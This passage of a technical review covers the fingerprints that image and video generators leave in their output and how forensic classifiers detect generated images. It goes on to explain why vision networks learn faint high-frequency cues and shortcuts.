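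Some regular patterns came from the training photographs instead. Diffusion models trained on bedroom pictures that were all JPEG-compressed at the same quality reproduced the eight-by-eight JPEG grid. Models of the same kinds trained on ImageNet, where the grid was barely visible, did not. A regular pattern in a generator's output can therefore be a technical trace copied from its training photographs rather than a product of its architecture.

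For newer generators, *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) identifies more precisely which decoder left a trace. An image that came out of a decoder changes very little when passed through the same autoencoder again, whereas a photograph changes more. Pandey passed 200 images from each of nine generators, and 200 photographs of matching sizes, through eight autoencoders and used a pretrained vision network to measure how much each image changed.

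With the threshold set to flag 5% of photographs, the matching autoencoder identified between 94% and 100% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL. Near-identical versions of the same autoencoders identified only 7% to 42%. The official SDXL release contains two versions whose weights differ slightly. One identified 7% of the SDXL images when Pandey shrank the photographs to matching sizes, and the other identified all of them. Pandey tried the successful version only after the other had failed, but luck is unlikely to explain a perfect score on 200 images.

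Images from different releases of one generator may therefore carry different traces, even if anyone assembling a training set would treat them as coming from the same source. Parts of the fingerprint could still match. The test measures how the whole autoencoder changes an image, and two versions with the same upsampling layers could still leave peaks at the same frequencies.

A weak reaction does not prove that a trace is absent either. DALL·E 3's decoder is itself a small diffusion model, which adds fresh noise. A test using OpenAI's released version of that decoder identified only 34.5% of DALL·E 3's images, barely more than tests using unrelated autoencoders. Pandey suggests that the added noise may prevent an image from coming back unchanged, but did not test this. Ordinary processing also weakens the trace. Classifiers trained to find it scored 19 to 27 percentage points lower when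 images were resized and saved as JPEGs, or mildly blurred.

### Restoring the untouched pixels

Inpainting can separate the decoder's trace from generated content. A user marks part of a photograph with a mask, and the model fills in that part. A latent diffusion model encodes and decodes the whole picture, which also slightly changes the pixels outside the mask. In a test called inpainting exchange, Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels outside the mask and left the generated region unchanged. If a forensic classifier recognised the generated content, restoring those pixels should have made little difference.

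The dataset contains 30,000 sets of three images: the original photograph, an inpainted version, and the inpainted version with its original background restored. The photographs showed faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes, and three models did the inpainting. Half the masks covered less than about 4% of the picture. All the images went through the same JPEG procedure so that they could not be told apart by file format.

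The team first measured the distance between the background's spectra before and after processing. Full inpainting produced a distance of 18.4. An autoencoder round trip without denoising produced 17.9, or 97.3% of that distance. Adding the denoiser while holding the latent codes fixed raised it to 18.2, another 1.6%. Restoring the original pixels brought it to zero.

These percentages describe regions that the denoiser was supposed to leave unchanged. In a wholly generated picture, the denoiser produces every code, so it could account for much more of the difference from photographs. The result is therefore compatible with the missing variance that Cozzolino and colleagues found, but it shows that the autoencoder can leave traces in regions where nothing was generated.

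Classifiers were highly sensitive to that mark. Corvi2023, a forensic classifier that relies on frequency traces, flagged 1% of untouched photographs as generated but 91% of photographs after a round trip. It still flagged 88% of hybrid images that kept the processed background but had the original pixels restored inside the mask, and only 11% of hybrids with generated content on the original background. Smoothing the edge of the mask made little difference, so the seam did not explain these results.

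The table gives the accuracy of several classifiers at telling real photographs from inpainted ones, where guessing would score 50%.

| Forensic classifier | Ordinary inpainting | Original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
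| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% |

UnivFD's performance barely changed because it was already poor. B-Free, whose training method is designed to remove biases in the data, held up best, but mainly on large edits. Restoring the background cut the share of edited images it detected from 95% to 51% when the mask covered at most 5% of the picture, but only from 100% to 99% when the mask covered more than 40%.

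The generated regions still contained usable evidence, since Corvi2023 was right about 75% of the time when given only the area inside the mask, whether or not the team had restored the background. On full images it apparently relied on the background because the trace covered a much larger area there. The experiment is a clear case of classifiers using a fingerprint instead of the content they were supposed to assess, but it did not test perception models.

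People can sometimes see the damage that the round trip does to real content. In a study with 153 people, restoring the background lowered their accuracy at spotting edited images from 63.8% to 56.2%. When the mask left the most eye-catching part untouched, accuracy fell by 15.5 points for portraits but only 0.6 points for indoor scenes. People had evidently noticed damage to faces that the edit was not meant to change.

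### Do newer autoencoders leave less?

Nebioglu and colleagues repeated the test with newer inpainting models and with RePaint, which works directly on pixels and leaves the background unchanged. The accuracy figures are for Corvi2023.

| Model | Channels in the code | Change in the background | Ordinary inpainting | Background restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 2.41 | 95.1% | 54.9% |
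| SDXL | 4 | 2.18 | 91.7% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 16 | 1.63 | 88.2% | 57.1% |
| RePaint | none | 0.00 | 54.8% | 54.8% |

The less a model changed the background, the harder its edits were to detect. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, one of them far from the rest. The small size of the improvement is more informative. FLUX.1 has four times as many channels as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the classifier still found its trace in most cases.

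In all three latent models, photographs with more high-frequency content had larger round-trip errors, with correlations of about 0.94. The correlation between a photograph's round-trip error and the total change from inpainting fell from 0.60 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.16 for both newer models, SDXL and FLUX.1. The 97.3% share may therefore not apply to the newer models, although the autoencoder's trace persists in them.

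### Generators that work on pixels

Generators without an autoencoder can also produce images with less high-frequency power than photographs. JiT, a recent diffusion model, works directly on pixels. It divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and predicts all 768 colour values of a patch together. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that between 0.5 and 0.7 cycles per pixel, a range that only diagonal waves can reach, its images had 6.69 decibels less power than photographs, or about a fifth as much.

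Changing what the network predicts at each step hardly helped. The team then froze the generator and added a small convolutional network, trained partly with an adversarial loss, to refine its output. The shortage shrank to 1.29 decibels, which leaves about three quarters of the normal power. FID was 1.81 both before and after, so a generator can have a good FID score despite a large spectral error.

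PixelDiT, another pixel-space generator, showed no such shortage. Unlike JiT, it has a separate pathway for pixel-level detail. The team suspects that JiT's shortage comes from its large patches and the lack of local processing within them. The success of the added network fits this explanation, but the network introduced both convolutions and an adversarial loss, and either could have caused the improvement.

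The familiar account that autoencoders lose high frequencies and pixel-space models keep them is therefore too simple. JiT's images lack high-frequency power even though it has no autoencoder, while the latent models in the same comparison showed no such deficit. Images with normal high-frequency power can also still be distinguished from photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues trained classifiers on images from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the best classifier separated PixelDiT's images from photographs almost perfectly.

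### Traces along time

Most video generators use an autoencoder that compresses time as well as space. In a common design, the encoder encodes the first frame as one step and each later group of four frames as another, so 13 frames become four steps. The decoder restores some positions in a group better than others, so frame quality rises and falls in a regular cycle, too slightly for viewers to notice.

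Sun and colleagues measured this cycle without access to the generator. They passed a short window of a video through the autoencoder of Wan 2.1, moved the start of the window forward by one frame, and repeated this for 24 starting points. The reconstruction error is lowest when the frame groups of Wan's autoencoder line up with those of the generator, so it dips every four frames. To cancel the effect of the content, they subtracted each frame's average error over all the windows that contained it.

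The study covered 39 variants of 31 generators, 36 of which could be compared fairly with real videos. In 30 of those 36, the cycle was significantly stronger than in real videos. For the median generator, 34% of clips exceeded a threshold that only 5% of real clips exceeded. A random Sora clip had a stronger cycle than a random real clip 90% of the time, and a random Kling 3.0 clip did 87% of the time. For Veo 3.1 the figure was only 58%, rising to 73% when the team analysed the videos at a higher resolution. Two older generators, Gen-2 and Pika, had a weaker cycle than real videos.

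The cycle can last longer than four frames. It lasted eight in Kling 3.0 and about five in Wan 2.6, which is what a four-frame cycle becomes when a video is converted from 24 to 30 frames per second.

Several controls suggest that the autoencoder causes the cycle. Real clips acquired it after being encoded and decoded by Wan's autoencoder, and all 163 had it in the same phase. Removing the first two frames shifted the phase by two frames. Compressing real clips with H.264, a widely used video format, did not produce the cycle, even with settings that treat frames in groups of four. The newer HEVC format left a weak four-frame cycle in some real videos, but in a different phase. The autoencoder's cycle was weaker in clips with little motion, and it faded in videos analysed at much less than their original resolution.

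Generated videos have spectral peaks like those of generated still images. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What Matters*, averaged the spectra of 150 videos per generator and found peaks along both space and time. The peaks appeared even in NOVA, an autoregressive generator. Compression with standard video formats removed every peak along time and most of those in space. It also added peaks in the horizontal and vertical directions to both real and generated videos. Diagonal peaks at medium to high spatial frequencies survived.

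This is compatible with the four-frame cycle, which Sun and colleagues could still measure after compressing every clip with H.264, because the two studies measured different things. A peak along time requires a faint pattern of pixel values to repeat exactly, and compression easily removes the repetition. The cycle requires only that some frames remain slightly better reconstructed than others. A video can therefore lose its temporal peaks and still carry a trace of how its decoder grouped the frames.

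## How easily generated images are told from real ones

A generator's trace can affect a vision model only if a network can extract it from ordinary pixels. Forensic classifiers offer the best evidence on this because researchers train them solely to tell generated images from real ones. Their scores need careful interpretation because some come from tests on the same generator that supplied the training images, and some reflect differences in file format as much as traces of the generator.

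### Texture cues

One of the simplest texture cues is how often particular brightness values occur side by side. A co-occurrence matrix P records this. Its entry P(i,j) is the number of times a pixel of value i has a neighbour of value j at a chosen distance and direction. The contrast of a texture is the average squared difference between the two values,

C = Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² · P(i,j) / n

where n is the number of pairs. Take two small patches with the same average brightness:

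| Grainy patch | Smoothed patch |
|---|---|
| 4 6 4 | 5 5 5 |
| 6 4 8 | 5 5 6 |
| 4 6 4 | 5 5 5 |

Each patch has six pairs of horizontal neighbours. In the grainy patch, the pair (4,6) occurs twice, (6,4) three times and (4,8) once. Five pairs differ by 2 and one by 4, so the contrast is (5 × 4 + 16)/6 = 6. In the smoothed patch, five pairs are equal and one differs by 1, so the contrast is 1/6, or about 0.17.

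Liu, Qi and Torr (2020), in *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection in the Wild*, measured contrast in skin patches from real and generated faces. Contrast between adjacent pixels was 43% lower in StyleGAN faces than in real ones, and 26% lower in faces from ProGAN, an earlier GAN. Contrast between pixels 20 apart was only 18% and 5% lower, respectively. The team suggests that convolutional generators make the values of nearby pixels too strongly correlated.

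Networks exploit such differences far better than people do. In the same study, 20 people studied thousands of labelled examples and then judged 1,000 faces each. They were right between 64% and 79% of the time, depending on the generator, and typically cited asymmetrical eyes or irregular teeth as clues. A standard network scored above 99.9%. It still scored at least 99.6% when given only a piece of cheek, and removing the colour made little difference. Smoothing away fine texture but keeping shapes and colours cut its accuracy to between 72% and 79%. Because a piece of cheek includes no teeth or earrings, the network must have been using texture.

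The full co-occurrence matrix contains more information than the contrast alone. In *Detecting GAN generated Fake Images using Co-occurrence Matrices*, Nataraj, Mohammed and colleagues (2019) fed a small network only the matrices for red, green and blue. It classified 99.7% of test images correctly when trained and tested on CycleGAN data, and 93.4% when trained on StarGAN data instead. Light JPEG compression of the test images lowered the CycleGAN score to 74.5%, but training on compressed images raised it to 93.8%.

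A Gram matrix applies a similar idea to the filters inside a network. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, then

G_ij = Σₖ F_ik · F_jk

Each entry in a Gram matrix is found by multiplying two filters' responses at every position in an image and summing the products. If both filters respond 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions, their entry is 2. If the second responds 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the entry is 0, even though each filter still responds equally often. The sum discards where features are in the image but keeps which ones occur together, and Portilla and Simoncelli found that representing textures requires this co-occurrence information. Liu and colleagues reported that adding Gram matrices to a standard network improved its recognition of faces from unfamiliar GANs by more than 10%.

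Other classifiers detect the effects of upsampling on neighbouring pixels. Nearest-neighbour upsampling creates two-by-two blocks of equal values. Later layers change these values by the same rule everywhere, so the differences within blocks can remain more regular than in a photograph. Another approach compares richly textured patches, such as foliage, with plain ones, such as sky, in the same picture. In a photograph, the same camera recorded both, whereas a generator may imitate plain patches more accurately than textured ones.

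### Training on one generator and testing on others

A classifier's high score on the generator it was trained on doesn't show that other generators share the same cue. Around 2019, several studies found that forensic classifiers failed on generators missing from their training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half from 20 ProGAN models that each produced one kind of object. They tested the classifier on images from eleven generators, including ProGAN.

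The classifier was scored by average precision, which measures how well it ranks generated images above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one about 50%. In one version of the experiment, each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and the same chance of being compressed as a JPEG.

| Test generator | No blur or JPEG in training | Blur and JPEG in training |
|---|---|---|
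| BigGAN | 72.2% | 88.2% |
| CycleGAN | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| GauGAN | 67.0% | 98.1% |
| SAN (enlarges photographs) | 93.6% | 63.9% |
| DeepFake (replaces faces) | 98.2% | 66.3% |
| Mean of all eleven | 90.1% | 90.8% |

The mean score hardly changed, but the scores for individual generators changed a lot. Blur and compression remove fine detail, so the classifier had to learn cues that survive them, and GANs apparently share more of those cues. SAN's output differs from a photograph only in fine detail, which blur removes. The team could not clearly explain the drop on DeepFake. The classifier still separated ProGAN images from real ones perfectly after blurring or compression, so ProGAN's traces were not confined to the highest frequencies.

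The variety of objects in the training set mattered more than the number of images. The mean score fell to 81.3% with only two kinds of object, but was still 87.8% with all 20 kinds and a tenth of the images.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly rules out content as an explanation. For each of 44,000 photographs, they fitted a separate copy of ProGAN's generator network to reproduce it, then trained a classifier to tell the reproductions from the originals. It scored 100% on StarGAN and 98.2% on CRN, a generator trained without an adversary, but 52.3% on StyleGAN and 49.0% on GauGAN. The reproductions showed the same scenes as the originals, so the differences the classifier learned must have come from the reconstruction. Some of those differences may have been lost detail rather than an added pattern, and some generators evidently didn't produce them.

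Average precision can make a classifier look more useful than it is, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance. With the threshold learned from ProGAN, a version of the classifier trained with less blur and compression correctly classified only 70.2% of BigGAN images and photographs, although the best possible threshold would have given 81.1%.

Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?*, applied a stricter test, allowing a classifier to mistake only 5% of photographs for generated images. At that limit, the ProGAN-trained ResNet-50 detected 45% of BigGAN images. Halving the size of test images severely hurt the performance of most classifiers in the study. ResNet-50 also shrinks images in its first layers, and removing that step was the most successful change they tried, raising accuracy on BigGAN from 59.2% to 93.5%. Perception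 models often shrink their input in the same way, so they may lose part of the generator's trace before they can use it.

### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Classifiers trained on older images usually fail on recent generators. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 published classifiers on seven newer generators, including FLUX.2, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. Several had scored 91% to 96% on GenImage, a widely used collection whose newest generators date from 2022. On the newer images, the classifiers mostly scored between 50% and 77%, and they typically mistook generated images for photographs. UnivFD, which uses features from the vision network CLIP, detected fewer than 3% of the images from each generator.

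Training on photographs and images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator, raised UnivFD's average accuracy on the seven generators from 50% to 79%, and that of NPR, which uses relations between neighbouring pixels, from 68% to 89%. The new images therefore contained usable cues that the detectors had not learned from their earlier training. NPR's accuracy fell to 68% under strong JPEG compression, but blurring barely affected it.

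*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains images from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026. Its real photographs match the generated images in subject, and all the images are saved as JPEG. Each classifier below was first tested as published, then retrained on 12,660 of these images and tested on the rest. The last column gives the retrained classifiers' accuracy on Treasure-37, a separate collection of images from 37 generators.

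| Forensic classifier | As published | Retrained, same collection | Retrained, Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues | 52.8% | 84.8% | 68.0% |
| Gram-Net of Liu and colleagues | 52.3% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| NPR | 51.8% | 70.5% | 67.9% |
| UnivFD | 52.9% | 78.5% | 62.0% |
| MAFDNet, the new classifier | none | 88.5% | 68.3% |

All 26 generators supplied training images, so the middle column does not test transfer to unseen generators. It does show that an ordinary ResNet-50 can learn to separate recent generated images from photographs with a fairly small training set. The last column shows how much of that success depended on the particular collection. Specialised texture features gave no advantage over the ResNet-50.

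MAFDNet also gives a rough idea of where the cues lie. One part analyses texture with fixed filters, and another the spectrum after shrinking the image to at most 128 pixels a side. Texture alone gave 80.9% accuracy, the spectrum alone 70.6%, and both together 88.5%. Shrinking removes much of the finest detail, so the spectral score suggests that usable differences between real and generated images remain at broader scales.

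Transfer can be better than these results suggest. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a classifier called FOX and reports a mean AUC of 93.4% on 14 generators released after December 2024. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph. Like average precision, it doesn't depend on a threshold, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracy figures in the table.

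One explanation for poor transfer is that generators leave different fingerprints. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, compared the average spectra of eight pairs of generators. Let Δ_A and Δ_B be the differences between each generator's log spectrum and that of photographs. If the two fingerprints occupy separate frequencies, then at every frequency

|Δ_A − Δ_B| = |Δ_A| + |Δ_B|

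The two sides of the equation had an average correlation of 0.87 across the pairs, and the team concludes that the fingerprints are largely separate. But the equation also holds when one generator has too much power at a frequency and the other too little, so the test can't distinguish separate fingerprints from opposite ones. Either kind would mislead a classifier trained on only one of the two generators. Video detection has a similar problem. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that NPR's AUC was 100% on the video generator it had trained on but averaged 69% over 20 sets of generated videos.

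### Simple classifiers on foundation-model features

Some of the best transfer comes from very simple classifiers. A vision foundation model is a large network, trained on a huge collection of images for general use, that turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. Cozzolino and colleagues kept several such networks fixed and trained only a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the features, to separate 162,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from an equal number of photographs. They then tested it on ten generators and on photographs from a different collection.

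The average AUC for telling generated images from real ones was 84.9% with OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and 96.9% with the newer MetaCLIP 2. DINOv3, which learns from images without captions or labels, reached 89.6%, 94.1% and 98.8% in three increasingly large versions of the same design. The largest version's lowest score was 92.2%, on images from Adobe's Firefly. All these scores are for images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a step that removes most of the upsampling peaks. JPEG compression and further resizing had little effect on the scores, but strong blur or noise lowered them.

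To find out what the classifiers relied on, the team tested them on the regenerated photographs described earlier, which a diffusion model had partly turned into noise and then restored. The classifiers' scores moved towards "generated" well before the pictures changed noticeably. Passing photographs through the autoencoder alone had a much smaller effect, lowering the share correctly recognised as real from 97.9% to 95.5%.

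The team then made hybrids of each photograph and its regenerated copy, taking the low frequencies from one and the high frequencies from the other. They did this both ways and varied the cutoff between low and high frequencies. The low frequencies largely determined whether a hybrid was classified as real or generated. Replacing only the lowest frequencies of a regenerated copy, up to a cutoff of 0.05, with those of the photograph shifted the classification from generated to real. Taking more low frequencies from the regenerated copy raised the score only up to a cutoff of 0.25.

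The resizing explains part of this result. The pictures were 512 pixels wide, and a 224-pixel grid can't represent waves above about 0.22 cycles per original pixel, so the classifiers got little information about the finest detail in either kind of hybrid. But resizing doesn't explain the strong effect of the lowest frequencies. These frequencies also carry lighting and broad colour, which regeneration may alter slightly without changing what the picture shows. The experiment used only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and only regenerated pictures that the classifiers had already recognised, so it doesn't show that every diffusion model leaves the same low-frequency trace.

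*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) explains the success of foundation-model features differently. It finds that photographs form a compact cluster in CLIP's features and that most generated images lie outside it. On this account, a classifier may not need a trace common to all generators, because it can recognise many kinds of departure from photographs. This explanation is compatible with the low-frequency result, since a shift in broad structure could move an image out of the cluster.

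*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) suggests that networks trained on images and captions can learn directly to tell generated images from real ones, because many pictures on the web come with text that identifies them as AI-generated. Starting the linear classifier from text descriptions of real and AI-generated images raised accuracy from 84.8% to 92.9% for one such network and from 81.4% to 98.5% for another. This is good evidence that those networks associate generated images with words about their origin. Captions can't explain DINOv3's results, because DINOv3 was trained without them.

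*Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents a method that requires no training on real and generated examples. It perturbs an image's frequencies and measures how the image's features respond. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did much worse than CLIP with this method, which at first seems to contradict DINOv3's success. This is possibly because their training makes them insensitive to small local changes. That would fit with Cozzolino and colleagues, who found DINOv3's useful cues in broad structure rather than fine detail.

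DINOv3 features only partly solve the problem of transfer. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a published classifier built on the largest DINOv3 model averaged 76.5% accuracy. It correctly classified about 94% of photographs and 87% of images from FLUX.1, but only 51% of images from FLUX.2 and 29% from Nano Banana 2. The gap between this result and the 98.8% AUC has several possible causes, because the two studies used different photographs, training data and measures.

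These features matter beyond forensics because engineers also use the same networks as backbones, the part of a perception model that turns pixels into features. Shrinking or compressing the images may remove upsampling peaks, but not necessarily a low-frequency difference that the backbone preserves. A perception model built on such a backbone could identify an image's source from its features without learning a new filter.

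### File formats and image sizes

Some of the accuracy of forensic classifiers comes from differences in file format and image size rather than from traces left by generators. In the GenImage dataset, the photographs are JPEG files, mostly saved at a quality setting of 96 out of 100, while the generated images are uncompressed PNG files. The photographs also come in many sizes, whereas each generator produces images of one fixed size. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising compression or the effects of resizing.

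Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, showed that a ResNet-50 trained on GenImage had partly learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph. When they compressed generated images, the classifier increasingly labelled them as real. Compression may also destroy the generator's traces, so they repeated the test on real photographs that had been stored without loss, which contain no such traces. The classifier labelled 80.5% of these as real when uncompressed, 94.8% after light compression and all of them after heavy compression.

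Classifiers also tended to make more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on. For example, one trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images did well on most photographs but poorly on very small ones.

The team then removed both differences from the training data. They selected photographs saved at quality 96, compressed the generated images to match, and kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. Enough photographs remained for the three GenImage generators that produce 512-pixel images (two versions of Stable Diffusion and the similar generator Wukong). Although the new training sets contained less than a quarter as many images, average accuracy across all eight GenImage generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, which has a different network design.

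Accuracy rose by more than 11 percentage points, when it should have fallen towards 50% if format and size had been the only cues. This is strong evidence that the images also contained transferable differences and that the easier cues had kept the networks from learning them fully. However, accuracy fell by about 7 points when classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, whose images are the same size, so the earlier score had evidently benefited from the matching sizes.

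These findings also cast some doubt on the benefit of augmentation in older work. According to Grommelt and colleagues, most of the photographs Wang and colleagues used were JPEGs later saved in another format. Random JPEG compression in training may therefore have helped both by hiding a difference in compression history between real and generated images and by encouraging the classifier to learn more robust traces.

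Newer collections still contain such differences. In DailyBench, photographs average 512 by 512 pixels and generated images 777 by 774. LTD, a forensic classifier that compares features between the layers of a pretrained network, averaged 92.8% on DailyBench after training on Qwen-Image. When Ding and colleagues trained it on their uniformly compressed images from 26 generators, it scored only 53.7% on DailyBench's FLUX.1 images and 52.7% on those from a newer Qwen-Image. Both collections took their photographs from the same large web dataset. Differences in size and processing could plausibly explain the gap, but neither study tested this.

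Controlling format and size doesn't remove every unwanted cue either. The GenImage photographs come from ImageNet, but Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of web images, so a classifier could tell the two collections apart by style. Some generators also add a watermark. The restored-background experiment also showed that a classifier can depend on autoencoder traces even in parts of a picture where nothing was generated.

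### Available cues and used cues

The linear classifiers show most clearly how a cue can be available without being used. Such a classifier computes

s = w · f + b

where f is the list of features, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Forensic training chooses the weights that best separate real from generated images. A model that identifies birds can use exactly the same features, but its training chooses weights that separate the species. Whether those weights also respond to the image's source depends on whether the source helps to predict the species in the training data, and on how far the two directions overlap in the features.

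Forensic accuracy measures how easily a network could identify an image's source if training rewarded it for doing so. The largest DINOv3, for example, would have the same AUC of 98.8% whether a bird classifier built on it ignored the source or relied on it heavily.

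## Why vision networks pick up fine detail

How likely a perception model is to use a generator's trace depends on how well networks detect fine detail and which cues they tend to learn in training. The main experiments on these questions used ordinary photographs or artificial patterns, and none trained a perception model on a generator's images.

### Detail that people barely see

Fine detail alone can be enough to identify objects. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed so much low-frequency content from ImageNet photographs that what remained was nearly invisible. A classifier trained and tested on these images still got about 50% right across 1,000 classes. A classifier that received only the lowest frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, scored above 30%.

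The team also added single waves to ordinary photographs. A normally trained classifier was sensitive to waves of every frequency except the lowest, and some waves cut its accuracy from 76% to below 30%. On an image 224 pixels wide, such a wave has a typical strength of about 7% of the brightness range. People can see a wave this strong, so the result doesn't show that a much fainter trace would have the same effect.

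Training can reduce this sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, adding random noise to the training images raised accuracy on one kind of grainy picture from 68% to 92%. It also lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 90% to 72%, because fog mainly changes the low frequencies, which the classifier now relied on more. But frequency doesn't explain everything, since training on noise with the same average spectrum as fog lowered accuracy on the densest fog from 74% to 46%.

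*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits CIFAR-10 photographs into low and high frequencies. It shows eight pictures for which a classifier's answer followed the barely visible high frequencies. The classifier got the low-frequency versions wrong, although people could hardly tell them from the originals. The researchers selected these eight pictures, so they don't show how common the effect is.

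In their other tests, training on low frequencies worked better. A network trained only on waves of up to 12 cycles across the picture scored 75% on complete photographs, while one trained only on higher frequencies scored 10%, no better than guessing, despite 98% accuracy on its training images. Yin and colleagues' high-frequency classifier did much better, but its test images had gone through the same filter as its training images.

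In ordinary training, the network learned from low frequencies first. The team suggests that low frequencies are more reliably related to the labels, since people assigned the labels by looking at the pictures. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network, increased the use of high frequencies, possibly because it evens out differences in signal strength. That would also make a faint trace easier to use.

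Object detection also depends on both low and high frequencies. The team tested RetinaNet, a model that draws boxes around objects, on 5,000 photographs. Its mean average precision, which measures how accurately it labels objects and places boxes, was 35.6% on the originals, 27.5% on their low frequencies and 10.7% on their high frequencies. But in 1,684 photographs, the model recognised some objects better after the team removed the high frequencies.

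### Changing the frequencies after training

*Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) tested what happens when the frequencies in images change between training and use but the objects remain recognisable. Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. One kept only frequencies of up to 11 cycles across the picture, and the other lacked the same randomly chosen tenth of all frequencies in every image. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer convolutional network.

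| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on low frequencies | Tested on random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random deletions | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on original images had a 23.4% error rate on low-frequency images, while a network trained on low-frequency images had an error rate of only 7.1%. The low-frequency images therefore contained nearly all the information needed, and most of the first network's errors came from its dependence on the missing high frequencies.

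The random deletions resemble a fingerprint in that every training image shared them. The network trained on these images still misclassified only 6.5% of the originals, about one percentage point more than a network trained on the originals. A regularity shared by all the training images can therefore disappear at test time with little loss of accuracy, at least when it carries no information about the class. The 28-point gap that Jo and Bengio emphasise appeared only when this network was tested on images without high frequencies.

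Deepening the network from 92 to 200 layers hardly changed the gaps. Training on all three versions nearly closed them, but Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network more abstract concepts. They think the network more likely became robust only to the particular changes it had seen.

### Why training adopts the easiest cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn the simplest cue that predicts the answer, even when a more complex cue is more reliable. Part of the reason is visible in the first step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Suppose a linear classifier receives two cues, z₁ and z₂, each equal to +1 or −1, and has to predict a label that is also +1 or −1. Cue i appears in the image with strength aᵢ and matches the label with probability ρᵢ. The classifier's score is

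s = w₁a₁z₁ + w₂a₂z₂

If both weights start at zero, the first step under the usual logistic loss changes each cue's contribution, wᵢaᵢ, in proportion to

aᵢ²(2ρᵢ − 1)

If a cue has strength 1 and is right 90% of the time, its contribution grows at a rate of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. For a cue of strength 3 that is right 80% of the time, the rate is 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, almost seven times as fast. Once the stronger cue classifies most examples correctly, fewer errors remain to make the network learn the more accurate one.

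A linear classifier can make up for this with enough training, but nonlinear networks often don't. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They trained networks on artificial data with a reliable cue and a stronger but less reliable one. Linear networks stayed close to the best possible balance, whereas nonlinear networks relied too much on the stronger cue, and more so with greater depth. For a simplified two-layer network, they calculated that the difference in reliance on the two cues has the same sign as

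a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where μ increases with a cue's predictivity. If both cues are equally predictive, the stronger one always has the advantage.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more extreme case, in which networks could use one simple but noisy cue or several complex cues that predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue and had a 5% error rate, and an extensive search over training settings did not help. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data, because it is hard to define a single cue in natural images.

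Availability also depends on how much of the picture a cue covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the class. The network favoured the colour of the larger shape, sometimes even when it was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a classifier rely more on the bird.

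A generator's trace is faint but often covers the whole picture. If a regular pattern changes each pixel of a 512-by-512 image by 0.5% of the brightness range, its total strength (the square root of the summed squared changes) equals that of a square mark about 26 pixels wide with twenty times the contrast. A network with a filter that matches the pattern could add up the evidence from all over the image, so a faint trace can still be available to it. Availability also depends partly on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the correct label increased.

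### Frequency shortcuts for single classes

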